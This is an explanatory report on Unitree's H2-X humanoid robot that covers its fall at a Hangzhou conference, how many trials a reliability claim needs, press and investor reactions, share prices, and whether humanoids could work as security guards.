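IRON's walk was so lifelike that some viewers had suspected a human performer. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported that an Xpeng vice president said the fall had eased that suspicion. The Standard's *Xpengs first humanoid robot falls and fails to get up* adds that IRON couldn't get up and staff carried it away. This is weak evidence, since an actor could also have fallen, stayed down and been carried away. Xpeng's chief executive had given better proof the previous November, when he cut open the robot's outer layer to show that nobody was inside. The H2-X's detached leg also rules out a person in a suit, but neither accident rules out a remote operator.

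Another Unitree robot had a widely shared crash two months before the H2-X fell. In August, an H1 was sprinting on an indoor track in Beijing before the World Humanoid Robot Games when it veered off near the finish, hit some equipment and broke at the waist. Mullick (2026) notes in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* that an H1 had set a humanoid record over 1,500 metres at the previous year's games. The H1 is an older model and it was running, so its crash adds little to what is known about the H2-X's flips. The OECD lists several other malfunctions from the same preparations, including robots that crashed into barriers or thrashed about. The list leaves out successful runs, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

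Clean performances sometimes spread as widely as falls. Videos of the Chengdu concert also went viral, and Elon Musk reposted them. On the evening of 22 October, the day of the fall in Hangzhou, the state news agency Xinhua published *Meet "real-life robot superhero"* (2026), a post that praised the H2-X's launch stunts and didn't mention the accident. People who follow humanoid robots online are likely to see the best takes and the worst falls. Ordinary runs, which would show how often the robots succeed, get much less attention.

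### Completion rates at competitions

Competitions can give a fairer picture, because the organisers set the course and can count the robots that don't finish. At the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026, a robot called Flash, made by the phone company Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. But only 47 of the 102 robot teams (46%) finished, according to official figures in Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*. In 2025, six of 20 teams (30%) finished, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026).

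Remote control seems to have made little difference to whether a robot finished. About 40% of the teams let their robots navigate autonomously, and 18 of those teams finished, or roughly 44%, compared with roughly 47% of the remote-controlled teams. The organisers multiplied the remote-controlled teams' times by 1.2 to encourage autonomy.

Robots could stop during the race and still finish. The time limit was three hours and 40 minutes, and Xinhua's photographs show engineers changing batteries and one robot falling. The 46% figure also covers many designs and teams, so it doesn't measure the reliability of any particular robot.

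The robot games in August were much larger, with 2,056 robots and 1,301 matches in 51 events, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). A full list of falls and abandoned runs would be useful, but the coverage focused on records, such as the 8.64-second 100-metre sprint in People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). A record is the best of many attempts, so it has the same selection effect as an edited video.

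### How many clean trials a claim needs

A flip that fails one time in 20 is good enough for a stage show. A guard robot could fall on the person it is protecting, so it would need a much lower failure rate, perhaps one in 1,000. Proving such a rate takes more trials than most people would expect.

If a robot fails with probability f, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small f:

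n ≈ 3 ÷ f

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At five minutes each, the trials would take 250 hours. If the robot failed once, the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

| Trials without a failure | Lowest compatible success rate | Example |
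|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | Five landings of one acrobatic movement |
| 11 | 76% | A humanoid opening a door |
| 20 | 86% | A G1 copying a person's ordinary movements |
| 177 | 98.3% | A G1 performing movements from text |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | None of the tests described here |

The third example comes from Ma and colleagues' tests with a sensor suit. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), gives 83.2% for 20 successes out of 20 because it uses a slightly stricter two-sided interval.

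After the simulation, Memmesheimer and Behnke ran 177 of the selected movements on a real G1, and the robot finished every one standing. This is an excellent result, but it is still consistent with a failure rate of 1.7%. The conditions were also much gentler than those of a kung fu show, because the researchers had removed movements that were too fast or too low and first ran each remaining one with the robot under a frame that would have caught it.

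Much smaller tests are normal in robotics. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot policies, warns that a 50% success rate measured over ten trials is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials for firm conclusions about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives about the same number for tests on real robots. A hundred trials are enough to distinguish a robot that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, but far too few to show that a robot fails only once in 1,000 attempts.

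Grading each trial can reduce the number needed. The same review describes a comparison of two policies that needs 80 trials if testers record only success or failure, but 18 if they grade how far the robot got. Unitree could similarly grade landings by how far the feet were from their target or how much the body wobbled. This would help its engineers choose the better of two policies, but would help less in estimating how often a rare accident happens.

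Thousands of trials can also mislead if they are too similar. *Physical AI* points out that trials may share a setup or an operator. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), all eleven door trials used the same laboratory door on the same night. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that the number of different objects matters, not the number of attempts. By the same reasoning, a claim that the H2-X can protect people from strangers should rest on the number of different attackers and places in the test, since even three thousand blocks against one actor on one mat would be little evidence of how the robot would perform in a wet car park.

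### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer can't repeat all this work, but can ask the manufacturer for the records that make a demonstration convincing:

- Continuous, unedited footage of every attempt, including what happened to the robot afterwards.
- The number of attempts and a definition of failure. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports 120 successes in 125 runs on a G1, and counts a fall, a safety shutdown or an unrecoverable loss of tracking as a failure.
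- The control method, with logs to support it. For *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), researchers operated a robot arm by remote control in every video and didn't tell the 326 participants.
- Tests by people with no stake in the result. In RoboArena, a project that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes, seven institutions compare robot policies without knowing which is which.
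- A list of what the manufacturer left untested. The researchers in the door study state that they didn't test walking through the doorway, because the walking controller wasn't working well.
- The average time between falls, and the time a repair takes.

A success rate is of little use without the number of attempts. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Even with that gap, there is an 11% chance that the second policy is actually better.

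A guard would spend most of its shift standing and walking, so falls per flip would also be the wrong measure for it. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) emphasises the mean time between failures and the mean time to repair. If a robot ran for 100 hours between falls and was out of action for two days after each one, it would be unavailable about a third of the time.

*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a benchmark close to this, in which the company Tommoro Robotics had a humanoid repeat a logistics job for an hour and recorded every time a person had to step in. With the company's own AI model, someone had to step in every 137 seconds on average, or about 26 times an hour. With a competing model, it was every 46 seconds. At the better rate, an eight-hour shift would need about 210 interventions. The benchmark doesn't cover walking patrols or fights, and the company was testing its own product, but the same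 method would suit a guard robot well.

An hour may be too short, though. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) found that a game-playing robot's hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about five and a half hours of continuous operation. Unitree advertises eight hours for the H2-X.

The rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts, as long as falls occur at a steady rate. To support a claim of 1,000 hours between falls, Unitree would need about 3,000 hours without a fall. Ten robots working eight hours a day could complete that in 38 days.

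## Reactions on social media, in the press and on the stock market

Online commenters judged the H2-X from a one-minute video and, a few days later, a short clip of the fall, with no test records to consult.

### After the video

On 22 October, the topic "Unitree robot demonstrated lifting a car to rescue people" reached the trending list on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. 快科技's *宇树H2-X机器人举起汽车救人引热议* (2026) reported this in the morning, and Global Times reported it in the afternoon.

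Most of the comments Global Times picked were favourable. One Weibo user called the rescue use "very practical". Others hoped that a single humanoid would one day be enough to watch the house. Another remembered that three years earlier "this thing could hardly stand steady", and was looking forward to the next Spring Festival Gala.

Only one of the quoted Weibo users raised a risk. He thought robot guards were a natural development, but said the control technology was key and had to "do good, not harm".

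An X user quoted in the same article was impressed by the eight-hour endurance, which applies only to standing, but thought autonomy, safety and reliability would matter more. "Now show us what this machine can do in real world," he wrote.

环球时报 collected reactions from abroad, most of them also about the car. The American technology vlogger JerryRigEverything wrote that lifting a car was far more impressive than selling popcorn, a dig at a Tesla robot that had served popcorn at one of the company's restaurants. A Kuwaiti science communicator called Unitree crazy. Some French users joked that shopkeepers could use such a guard during riots, and others joked about the scene with the child doll.

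One commenter argued that the robot would be a great help to rescuers if it could really lift a car alone. He posted a video of a real accident in which passers-by had to find many helpers before they could move a car off a victim. 环球时报 noted that some people doubted the lift.

### How the press presented the launch

Xinhua was the most enthusiastic. In a short post, it asked whether the H2-X was a "real-life robot superhero", said the robot took a four-metre drop "in stride", and invited readers to name their favourite move. It included no caveats about props, retakes or who was controlling the robot. Caveats would have spoiled the effect of a social media post, but many people probably see such posts and never read a longer article.

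凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal ifeng, was much more careful. Its article, one of the earliest, appeared just before 4 p.m. on launch day. It stated in bold type that the video did not show the robot could carry out such rescues by itself in real surroundings. It also noted that Unitree had not disclosed the test conditions behind the eight-hour figure.

The Korean article by 김 put a similar warning in its opening paragraph. After listing the stunts, it said Unitree had not published detailed hardware specifications or explained how it produced the movements.

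Landymore, writing for the American site Futurism, called the robot "fearsome" and wrote that the same footage implied its violent abilities were no longer just for show. He also asked whether the robot would know when to intervene without being told, and recalled earlier videos of Unitree's G1 kicking a child in the chest and hitting a man in the nose.

Landymore's alarm and Xinhua's admiration both depend on the robot being about as capable as it looks. If the car was a lightened prop and the knife fight was choreographed, the H2-X is less useful than Xinhua suggested and less dangerous as a fighter, though it could still hurt someone by falling on them or kicking at the wrong moment.

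Chinese and foreign coverage did not differ consistently. 凤凰网科技 was more cautious than many foreign outlets, and even the state-run 环球时报, which said in its headline that the robot had left foreigners dumbstruck, mentioned the "for reference only" notice on the car scene.

### After the fall

Global Times reported on 25 October that Weibo users had mixed reactions to the fall. Some considered such faults a natural part of technical progress. Others replied that Unitree should keep them to a minimum even though the robot was not yet in mass production.

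These positions are compatible. Falls are normal during development, and people can still expect a company to find most of the faults before it shows the robot to an audience.

Three users offered more specific advice. One said the accident was no reason to reject robots altogether, but the movement algorithms and mechanical design both needed work. Another wanted a more rigid structure. The third argued that designers should consider material strength and spare capacity as well as speed, and that the robot needed extensive testing. The request for testing is the soundest, because it doesn't depend on guessing the cause. A more rigid leg isn't necessarily stronger, and it can make a landing harder.

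Bianews reported that many users joked that the guardian robot could not even guard itself. The joke works because Unitree itself marketed the H2-X as a "Guardian", so the fall was not only embarrassing but also contradicted the robot's name.

Global Times did not include the joke. The three users it quoted individually after the fall all made constructive suggestions, so its article gave a milder picture of the reaction.

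The angriest comments came from a forum for Unitree's investors. 股友951015ng23 (2026), posting on the evening of 24 October, argued that either the company had not taken the conference seriously, which would be a problem of attitude, or its earlier tests had never shown that the leg could break, which would be a problem with the product. The poster called both problems serious. It is also possible that Unitree knew the flip sometimes failed and accepted the risk, as stage performers often do.

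The next morning, Lurenjie888 (2026) dismissed the show as remote-controlled rubbish and asked what justified a valuation in the hundreds of billions of yuan. The post gave no evidence of remote control and called the side flip a backflip. People on such a forum may own the shares or have lost money on them, and so have reasons to exaggerate in either direction.

### How much the comments can show

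Reporters chose nearly all of these comments, and most of those from Weibo appeared in one state-run newspaper, Global Times. It wrote that "most users" on Weibo were amazed by the technology but gave no count. Its two articles quote or paraphrase eight users, five after the video and three after the fall.

Eight people would be too few to estimate public approval even if the newspaper had picked them at random. If all eight had approved of the robot, the true approval rate could still have been as low as 69%, by the same arithmetic as for the robot trials. A reporter looking for interesting comments doesn't pick people at random, so the true rate could have been lower still.

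The reports may also draw on the same posts. 快科技's headline quoted a user who was looking forward to the Gala, and more than seven hours later Global Times published a very similar comment, probably from the same popular post.

The coverage cites no poll about the H2-X, and its only count of reactions is the 7,000 likes that 环球时报 reported for JerryRigEverything's post. He has more than ten million followers, so many of those likes probably reflect his popularity, and some people may just have enjoyed the joke about Tesla. The trending topic on Weibo is better evidence of wide interest, but topics also trend when people mock them or argue about them.

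The comments are still useful for showing which uses and risks people raised unprompted. Some wanted a robot to guard the house, some wanted one to help at accidents, and at least one person worried about harm. The comments don't show how common these views were. They also don't show whether the fall changed anyone's mind, because different people were quoted before and after it.

### The share price on 23 October

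On Friday 23 October, the day after the fall, Unitree's shares rose by the daily limit of 20% and closed at 624 yuan, valuing the company at about 252 billion yuan, or $38 billion. It was the first time the shares had hit the upper limit since their listing in August, according to an article that afternoon from 金融界, a Chinese financial news site. Another 金融界 article gives the closing price as 604 yuan, which must be a misprint because the company value in the same article matches only a price of 624 yuan.

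Robot shares in general rose on the day Unitree's jumped, although Bianews contrasted the jump with the broken leg and wrote that Unitree's shares had risen against the trend. According to 金融界's *宇树科技封死首个20cm涨停* (2026), an index of Chinese robot companies gained 4.1%. Estun (埃斯顿), which makes industrial robots, also hit its daily limit, and Leaderdrive (绿的谐波), which makes gears for robot joints, gained more than 5%. 东方财富网's *宇树科技涨停 本周累计涨超46% 市值重返2500亿* (2026) lists several more companies at their limits.

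Robotics stocks also rose in Hong Kong. By mid-afternoon, the humanoid maker UBTech was up 6.8% and the simulation company 51World (五一视界) was up 26%, according to 证券时报's *宇树科技，首次“20cm”涨停！港股机器人板块也走强* (2026). A 51World subsidiary had just joined an Nvidia safety programme, which may have contributed to its rise.

The rally also began before the video appeared. Unitree's shares reached their lowest point, 404.03 yuan, on 15 October. They rose 16% on 19 October, two days before the launch, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan*. On 20 October, Unitree had to publish a notice about the unusual gains, in which it warned that the humanoid industry was still at an early commercial stage.

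| Date in 2026 | Share price in yuan | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | 845 at the close | First day of trading |
| 15 October | 404.03 at the lowest | Lowest price since the listing |
| 19 October | 495.92 at the close | Rise of 16% |
| 22 October | 520 at the close (calculated) | The fall in Hangzhou, the day after the video |
| 23 October | 624 at the close | Rise of 20% |
| 26 October | 672 at the close | First trading day after reports of the fall spread widely |
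| 10 November | 809 during the day | Brief high |
| 20 November | 590 at the close (calculated) | Last trading day before another 20% rise |
| 23 November | 708 at the close | Rise of 20% |

The shares gained only about 5% from the close on 19 October to the close on 22 October, a period that includes the launch. If the video had greatly impressed investors, the shares would probably have risen more on 22 October, although bad news or profit-taking could have hidden the effect.

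The robot's fall is even harder to connect with the next day's rise in the share price. Many investors who bought on Friday had probably not heard of the accident, because reports of it spread widely only over the weekend, when the exchange was closed. The shares gained another 7.7% on Monday, so the news didn't start a sell-off, but they might have risen further without it.

### What analysts and financial reporters credited

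Financial reporters offered several explanations for the rise in Unitree's share price on 23 October but tested none of them. TechWeb's *宇树科技20CM涨停 市值重回2500亿元* (2026) cited consumer spending figures from the Commerce Ministry. 金融界 reports the relevant figure, a 22.6% rise in sales of intelligent robots on major shopping sites in the first three quarters of the year. Unitree's own revenue grew 48.5% in the first half, so it is hard to see why this figure would add a fifth to the company's value in a day.

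金融界 considered the Hangzhou conference the main trigger, mostly because Wang Xingxing forecast there that physical AI was close to a breakthrough. It also described a demonstration at the conference in which a G1 controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 recognised a drawing, changed paint colours, washed its brush and added to the picture, reportedly without a script or training for the task. Investors looking for signs of a robot "brain" would have learned more from this than from a kung fu routine. Neither of the site's two articles from 23 October mentions the H2-X.

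The same site also listed news from abroad. Tesla had told shareholders that its third-generation Optimus humanoid was ready for mass production, Nvidia had expanded its software for robot developers, and OpenAI was hiring for a new robotics team. The Chinese brokerage Kaiyuan Securities (开源证券) predicted that physical AI could become the largest market for AI after coding. The shares had also fallen by more than 60% from their opening price, and steep falls often attract buyers hoping for a rebound.

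By the following Monday, 金融界's *宇树科技升至A股第五高价股 7天累涨超60%* (2026) had named the video, alongside Wang's speech, as news behind the rise in Unitree's share price. It also said that Unitree's humanoids were moving from stage performance towards real use. It offered no evidence that investors had bought for this reason.

Analysts who had published price targets thought the shares were worth much less than Friday's close. JPMorgan's target was 300 yuan, less than half that price. The bank cited the high price relative to sales, the growing number of competitors and American export controls. Nomura's target was 370 yuan, which 金融界 says was based on 25 times expected earnings in 2027. That would require a profit of about 6 billion yuan, more than three times Unitree's revenue in 2025, so the multiple probably refers to sales.

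Unitree urged caution again in a notice on the evening of 26 October. It said its shares were trading at 465 times the past year's earnings per share, compared with an average of about 39 for makers of general equipment. At that average, the share price would be only about 56 yuan, though investors usually pay more for fast-growing companies. Unitree also listed the stability of movement control among the obstacles between laboratory demonstrations and large-scale use, but as a general warning about the technology, not an explanation of the robot's fall.

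### The shares since then

The shares kept rising after the warning. CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* (2026) reported the gain on 27 October, and Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026) reported that the shares briefly reached 809 yuan on 10 November. By 20 November they had dropped to about 590 yuan, below their price on the day after the robot's fall.

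On 23 November Unitree's shares rose by the 20% limit again and closed at 708 yuan. Zhang (2026), in *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally*, linked the rise to policy support and optimism about the industry, on a day when other robot shares and the main Chinese indices also rose. Unitree's shares were then 13% above their close on 23 October but 36% below the price at which they had opened in August.

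## Could a humanoid robot work as a security guard?

Most of a guard's work is walking, watching and reporting, and robots in several countries already do some of it, mostly on wheels or four legs. The H2-X video advertises a much rarer part of the job, stopping an attacker. No humanoid now in trials or on duty is known to do that.

### Robots already on guard duty

The best-documented group of robots directs traffic in Hangzhou, Unitree's home city. A local company, SUPCON Information, has had 15 of its T2 robots on the streets there since May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The T2 is 1.88 m tall, weighs 98 kg and moves on wheels, though the press often calls it a humanoid. It uses cameras and radar to spot riders without helmets and vehicles that stop over the line, gives a polite warning,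 and makes traffic-police gestures in time with the lights. SUPCON says the robots move between pre-set positions without remote control, while police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

The T2 can't stop anyone. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) explains that the robot records a violation and forwards the file to a police centre, where a person decides what to do.

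SUPCON says the 15 robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and cut monthly cases of riding without a helmet and crossing stop lines by over 40%. Reuters could not verify either figure. The first is plausible, since it works out to about 100 warnings per robot per day. The second is harder to interpret, because the report doesn't compare these junctions with similar ones that had no robot, or only a camera and a loudspeaker. The report also doesn't give the robot's price.

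A better-known project on China's border with Vietnam has produced fewer results so far. In November 2025, the Shenzhen humanoid maker UBTech announced a $37 million contract for it with a humanoid testing centre. Business Recorder's *Humanoid robots to trial guiding crowds at Chinese border crossings* (2025) described the project as a trial of border management, logistics and factory patrols, and noted that UBTech had not said whether AI or remote operators would control the robots. According to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*, the contract (264 million yuan) also covers an AI education project, so its value doesn't show what each robot costs.

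*Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?* (Wojciechowska, July 2026) reported that UBTech's Walker S2 robots had started work at a busy border crossing. But the photographs Xinhua published in October, after a press visit to the robot centre and a neighbouring education base in Fangchenggang, show only staff using humanoids to collect training data and other humanoids dancing, carrying objects and changing their own batteries for visitors. Some robots may also be working at the crossing, but it would be odd for Xinhua, the state news agency, to leave that out.

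UBTech's property project is still a plan. The company has set up a joint venture with C&D, a supply-chain and property firm in Xiamen, and hopes to sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030. Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026) lists security inspection among the planned uses, along with warehousing and services in public spaces.

Also in Xiamen, the technology company SDIC Intelligence (国投智能) lined up 100 security robots on 31 July, ready for deployment in several parts of China. Xinhua describes three types: a four-wheeled robot for outdoor patrols, an indoor robot that also greets visitors, and a humanoid that patrols and carries things. Xinhua doesn't say how many of the 100 are humanoids. All of them report anything unusual to a shared platform, and human guards assess it and respond.

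A humanoid robot patrolled the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, reports that the DR02, made by the local company DEEP Robotics, walked preset routes, covered blind spots between fixed cameras and warned people who crossed the road. It is 1.78 m tall and can work in heavy rain. The trial lasted only one day, and neither the maker nor the police published a price or results.

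Police outside China are at an earlier stage. In Toluca, Mexico, a police command centre is testing a humanoid called Ceci and a four-legged robot called K5, both lent free by the supplier. iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (2026) reports that the robots aren't ready to patrol the streets, because they still rely on basic routines and movements programmed at the factory. Ceci's duties are clerical. It receives alerts, looks up records and writes summaries. The robots' connection to police databases is between a quarter and half complete.

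Singapore has committed $100 million (presumably Singapore dollars) to a centre that develops humanoids for its police, civil defence and prison services. It wants them working beside officers by 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). The planned jobs include handling chemical leaks, examining the scene of an explosion, searching prison cells and restocking ambulances. A minister said officers would still provide the judgement, empathy and leadership.

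### The parts of a guard's job

A guard's job has at least eight parts, and a humanoid body helps with only some of them.

| Task | What the machine has to do | What robots do today | Does a humanoid body help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Follow a route, avoid people and recharge | Wheeled and four-legged robots do this regularly | On stairs and at ordinary doors |
| Notice | Detect a person, noise or open door that is out of place | Many do this, with errors in glare and rain | Very little |
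| Identify | Match a face, badge, number plate or object | Software can do this at close range in good light | No |
| Judge a threat | Work out what someone intends from behaviour and context | They pass the decision to a person | No |
| Warn | Speak, flash lights or gesture | This is common | A little, because people understand arm signals |
| Call for help | Send a location and pictures to a control room | This is common | No |
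| Intervene physically | Block, hold or disarm someone without needless harm | Almost none do this | Yes, if the robot is strong, steady and precise |
| Give aid | Fetch equipment, move debris, help a casualty | Some carry objects in trials | Yes, mainly because of the hands |

Patrol is the easiest part of a guard's job to automate. In Guangdong province, four-legged robots already patrol industrial parks, hospitals and campuses around the clock, according to 羊城晚报's *机器人集中"上岗"广东公共服务* (2026). Nearly 20 more inspect unstaffed electricity substations in Dongguan. Four-legged robots can climb stairs and are harder to knock over than humanoids, so the ability to walk is a poor reason to choose a humanoid. A humanoid is better at opening doors with handles, though a building's owner can also install doors that open on a radio signal from the robot.

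A robot's cameras matter much more than its body for noticing and identifying things. A humanoid carries its cameras at about head height, where a parked van or a group of people can block the view. A camera on a four-metre pole sees over both and costs far less, but it can't move to see behind the van. DEEP Robotics says its marathon robot covers such blind spots, and a wheeled robot could also do this on flat ground.

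Every deployment with a clear division of labour leaves it to people to judge threats. SUPCON's robots forward their recordings to the police, and the Xiamen robots send theirs to guards. This is sensible when a mistake can be corrected a minute later. For example, an officer can check the picture afterwards to see whether a cyclist was wearing a helmet.

The patrol robots that come closest to physical intervention are also in Guangdong. 羊城晚报 reports that they can trigger linked devices that throw a net over a target from a distance. The paper doesn't say whether anyone has used a net on a real intruder, or who decides to fire it. Unlike a kung fu kick, a net works from a distance and doesn't require a robot to keep its balance while hitting someone.

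Hands would be most useful for first aid, but the planned uses are modest. Singapore wants humanoids to restock ambulances, which means moving boxes. Treating a patient is much harder, because the robot would have to press on a wound or support a neck with the right force while the patient moved.

### A person runs at the client

To work as a bodyguard, the H2-X must judge a threat and intervene within a couple of seconds. If a client were standing beside the robot in a car park and a man 10 m away started running towards them at 5 m/s with something in his hand, he would reach them in two seconds.

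| Time | Runner's distance | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 s | 10 to 8.5 m | Detect the runner and predict his path |
| 0.3 to 0.8 s | 8.5 to 6 m | Find his hand and identify the object |
| 0.8 to 1 s | 6 to 5 m | Judge whether this is an attack and choose a response |
| 1 to 2 s | 5 to 0 m | Shout, move into position and brace |

These times are rough estimates, not measurements of any robot. The last second is set aside for movement because a humanoid has to shift its weight before it can take even one quick step. That leaves about one second for all perception and judgement.

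Identifying the object may be the hardest task in that second. If a camera has a 90° field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 8 mm at a distance of 8 m. A knife blade 15 cm long and 3 cm wide fills about 18 by 4 pixels, and a folded umbrella or a rolled-up magazine held at an angle might fill the same area. If the hand swings at 3 m/s and the camera exposes each image for a hundredth of a second, the blade moves 3 cm and blurs by its own width. A camera with a narrower view would show more detail, but the robot would first have to point it at the correct hand.

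The robot also needs context, because the client's brother running over to return a phone may move in the same way as a stranger running over with a knife. A human bodyguard would often know the brother, or would have noticed the stranger waiting by the exit for ten minutes. A robot that had tracked everyone in the car park could use the same clues, so how well it watches beforehand may matter more than how fast it reacts.

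Passing the decision to a person, as the robots on duty now do, would be too slow here. A remote operator who was already watching might need a second to recognise the danger and press a button, and the video link could add a delay. By then, the runner would have almost reached the client.

A robot that stood in a runner's way would probably go over backwards, possibly onto the client. If an 80 kg man running at 5 m/s hits a 70 kg robot and they move off together, their speed is 80 × 5 ÷ 150 ≈ 2.7 m/s, several times the change in speed a humanoid gets from a typical push in training. The robot would do better to shout early, so the client can move, and to stand slightly to one side of the runner's path with an arm out.

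### False alarms and missed attacks

Few people who run towards someone while holding an object are attackers. Most are late for a train, returning a dropped wallet or hoping for an autograph. Suppose one in 10,000 is an attacker and the robot recognises 99% of attackers. Both figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and the share of attackers would be higher for a client who has received death threats.

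| Attackers per 10,000 runners | Harmless runners the robot misjudges | False alarms | Attackers recognised | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

SUPCON claims an accuracy of more than 95% for its traffic robots but doesn't say exactly how it measures this. That could be good enough for spotting riders without helmets. If one rider in ten has no helmet and the robot correctly classifies 95% of riders both with and without helmets, then 95 of every 140 warnings are correct, or 68%. With the same accuracy, only one alarm in 500 about an attacker is real, as the first row of the table shows, because attackers are much rarer than riders without helmets.

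Whether the robot should act on an alarm depends on the harm each kind of mistake causes. Kicking one innocent person might count as 1 unit of harm and a successful knife attack as 20. With those values, one attacker per 10,000 runners and a 1% error rate, a robot that kicked on every alarm would prevent at most 20 units of harm and cause about 100.

A robot that only shouts and puts out an arm might stop half the attacks and do 0.05 units of harm per false alarm, as when a friend gets a fright or a bruise. At those rates, it would prevent about 10 units of harm and cause 5. If a knife attack counts as 100 units instead of 20, kicking prevents about as much harm as it causes, while the gentler response prevents about 50 units and still causes 5.

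In this calculation, failing to recognise 1% of attackers adds only 0.2 units of harm per 10,000 runners, at 20 units an attack, so the robot can wait for stronger evidence before using force. If stricter settings cut the error rate to 0.1% but made the robot miss 30% of attackers, kicking would prevent about 14 units of harm and cause 10, a small gain instead of a large loss. The client might reasonably object to a robot that misses that many attackers, and someone paying for a bodyguard may give strangers' injuries less weight than the strangers would.

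### The case for a humanoid guard and the objections

The most convincing argument for a robot guard is that it keeps people out of danger. Singapore's plans rely on this argument, and they make sense for a chemical leak or a building that might collapse, where losing a robot is better than losing an officer. The argument is weaker for ordinary guarding. If a robot patrols a car park and calls a human guard when it finds an intruder, it has taken over the patrol, which was usually safe, but the guard still has to deal with the intruder, which is the most dangerous part.

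Falls further weaken the case for a humanoid guard. An H2-X that falls during a patrol may injure the person beside it, and one that loses a leg, as happened in Hangzhou, can't continue its patrol. A humanoid also has to keep balancing, so a flat battery can bring it down unless it sits or docks first, while a wheeled robot can stay upright with its motors off.

Long shifts are the second attraction. "It doesn't get tired," SUPCON's Cao Hui said of the T2. He said it works from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., though Popa reports eight to nine hours a day, so the longer figure may include breaks for charging. If the H2-X lasted about five and a half hours on a mixed shift, as estimated earlier, it would need four or five fresh batteries a day to guard a building round the clock. The Walker S2 can change its own battery, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.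 That largely solves the problem of short battery life in a warehouse or lobby with a battery station nearby, but not for a robot bodyguard whose client is out walking.

The cost of using a robot guard depends on how many people are still needed to support it. According to Xinhua, China's guarding industry employs 6.76 million people and has revenue of just over 360 billion yuan a year, or about 53,000 yuan per worker. The average wage must be lower, since the revenue also pays for equipment and profit. One standard H2 costs 199,000 yuan, nearly four times the annual revenue per worker.

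A post that needs someone at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or three and a half guards working 48 hours each. At 53,000 yuan per guard, that costs about 186,000 yuan a year. Two H2s taking turns, each lasting four years, would cost about 100,000 yuan a year before repairs, electricity and software. But someone has to answer their alarms. If one human post backs up five robot posts, it adds 37,000 yuan to the cost of each, and the total of 137,000 yuan leaves some room for repairs. If every robot post needs its own human post, the total is 286,000 yuan, which is 100,000 yuan more than using guards alone. A wheeled robot or cameras might do the same patrols for less, so paying for a humanoid makes sense only if the job involves climbing stairs, opening doors or lifting things.

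SDIC Intelligence plans to rent out its robots and charge according to results. The supplier would lose income whenever a robot was out of action, which would reduce a guarding company's risk and give the supplier a good reason to count falls carefully.

Given the forces involved, it is doubtful that the robot could lift an ordinary car by the bumper unaided in a rescue, and a person with a jack could do it more safely. The H2's published strength is much better suited to smaller jobs, such as dragging away a fallen branch or carrying a fire extinguisher upstairs, which would also be useful more often.

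The best argument for the humanoid shape is that it can use stairs and doors. At the opening of the Singapore centre, a humanoid turned a wheel by hand, and 羊城晚报 reports that humanoids in Guangdong can operate high-voltage cabinets. A four-legged robot without an arm can do neither. Guards do some work like this, such as checking locks or shutting a valve during a leak, but an owner putting up a new building can remove much of the need for it.

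Deterrence is the hardest benefit to estimate. SUPCON's 40% is the only measured effect from any of these deployments, and it concerns traffic offences by people who mostly meant no harm. A burglar might stay away from a large robot with cameras, or he might push it over or learn that it can't touch him. To find out, a property company could put robots in a random half of its car parks, put cameras and loudspeakers in the rest, and compare break-ins over a year or more. The first few weeks would be a poor guide because people behave differently around something new.

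A guard robot could also be hacked, giving the attacker control of its cameras, its map of the building and its strong limbs. In 2025, security researchers found flaws in several Unitree robots that could let outsiders take control of them. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had fixed most of the flaws, but that statement predates both the H2 and the H2-X. A buyer should ask for an independent security test of the model on sale, and for an alarm in the control room whenever a robot loses its network connection, since a silent failure would help an intruder. In AsiaOne's report, Zhang Guibing, an executive at the robot maker AiMOGA, named data protection, certification and links to police computer systems as obstacles to selling police robots abroad.

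### When robots might be ready

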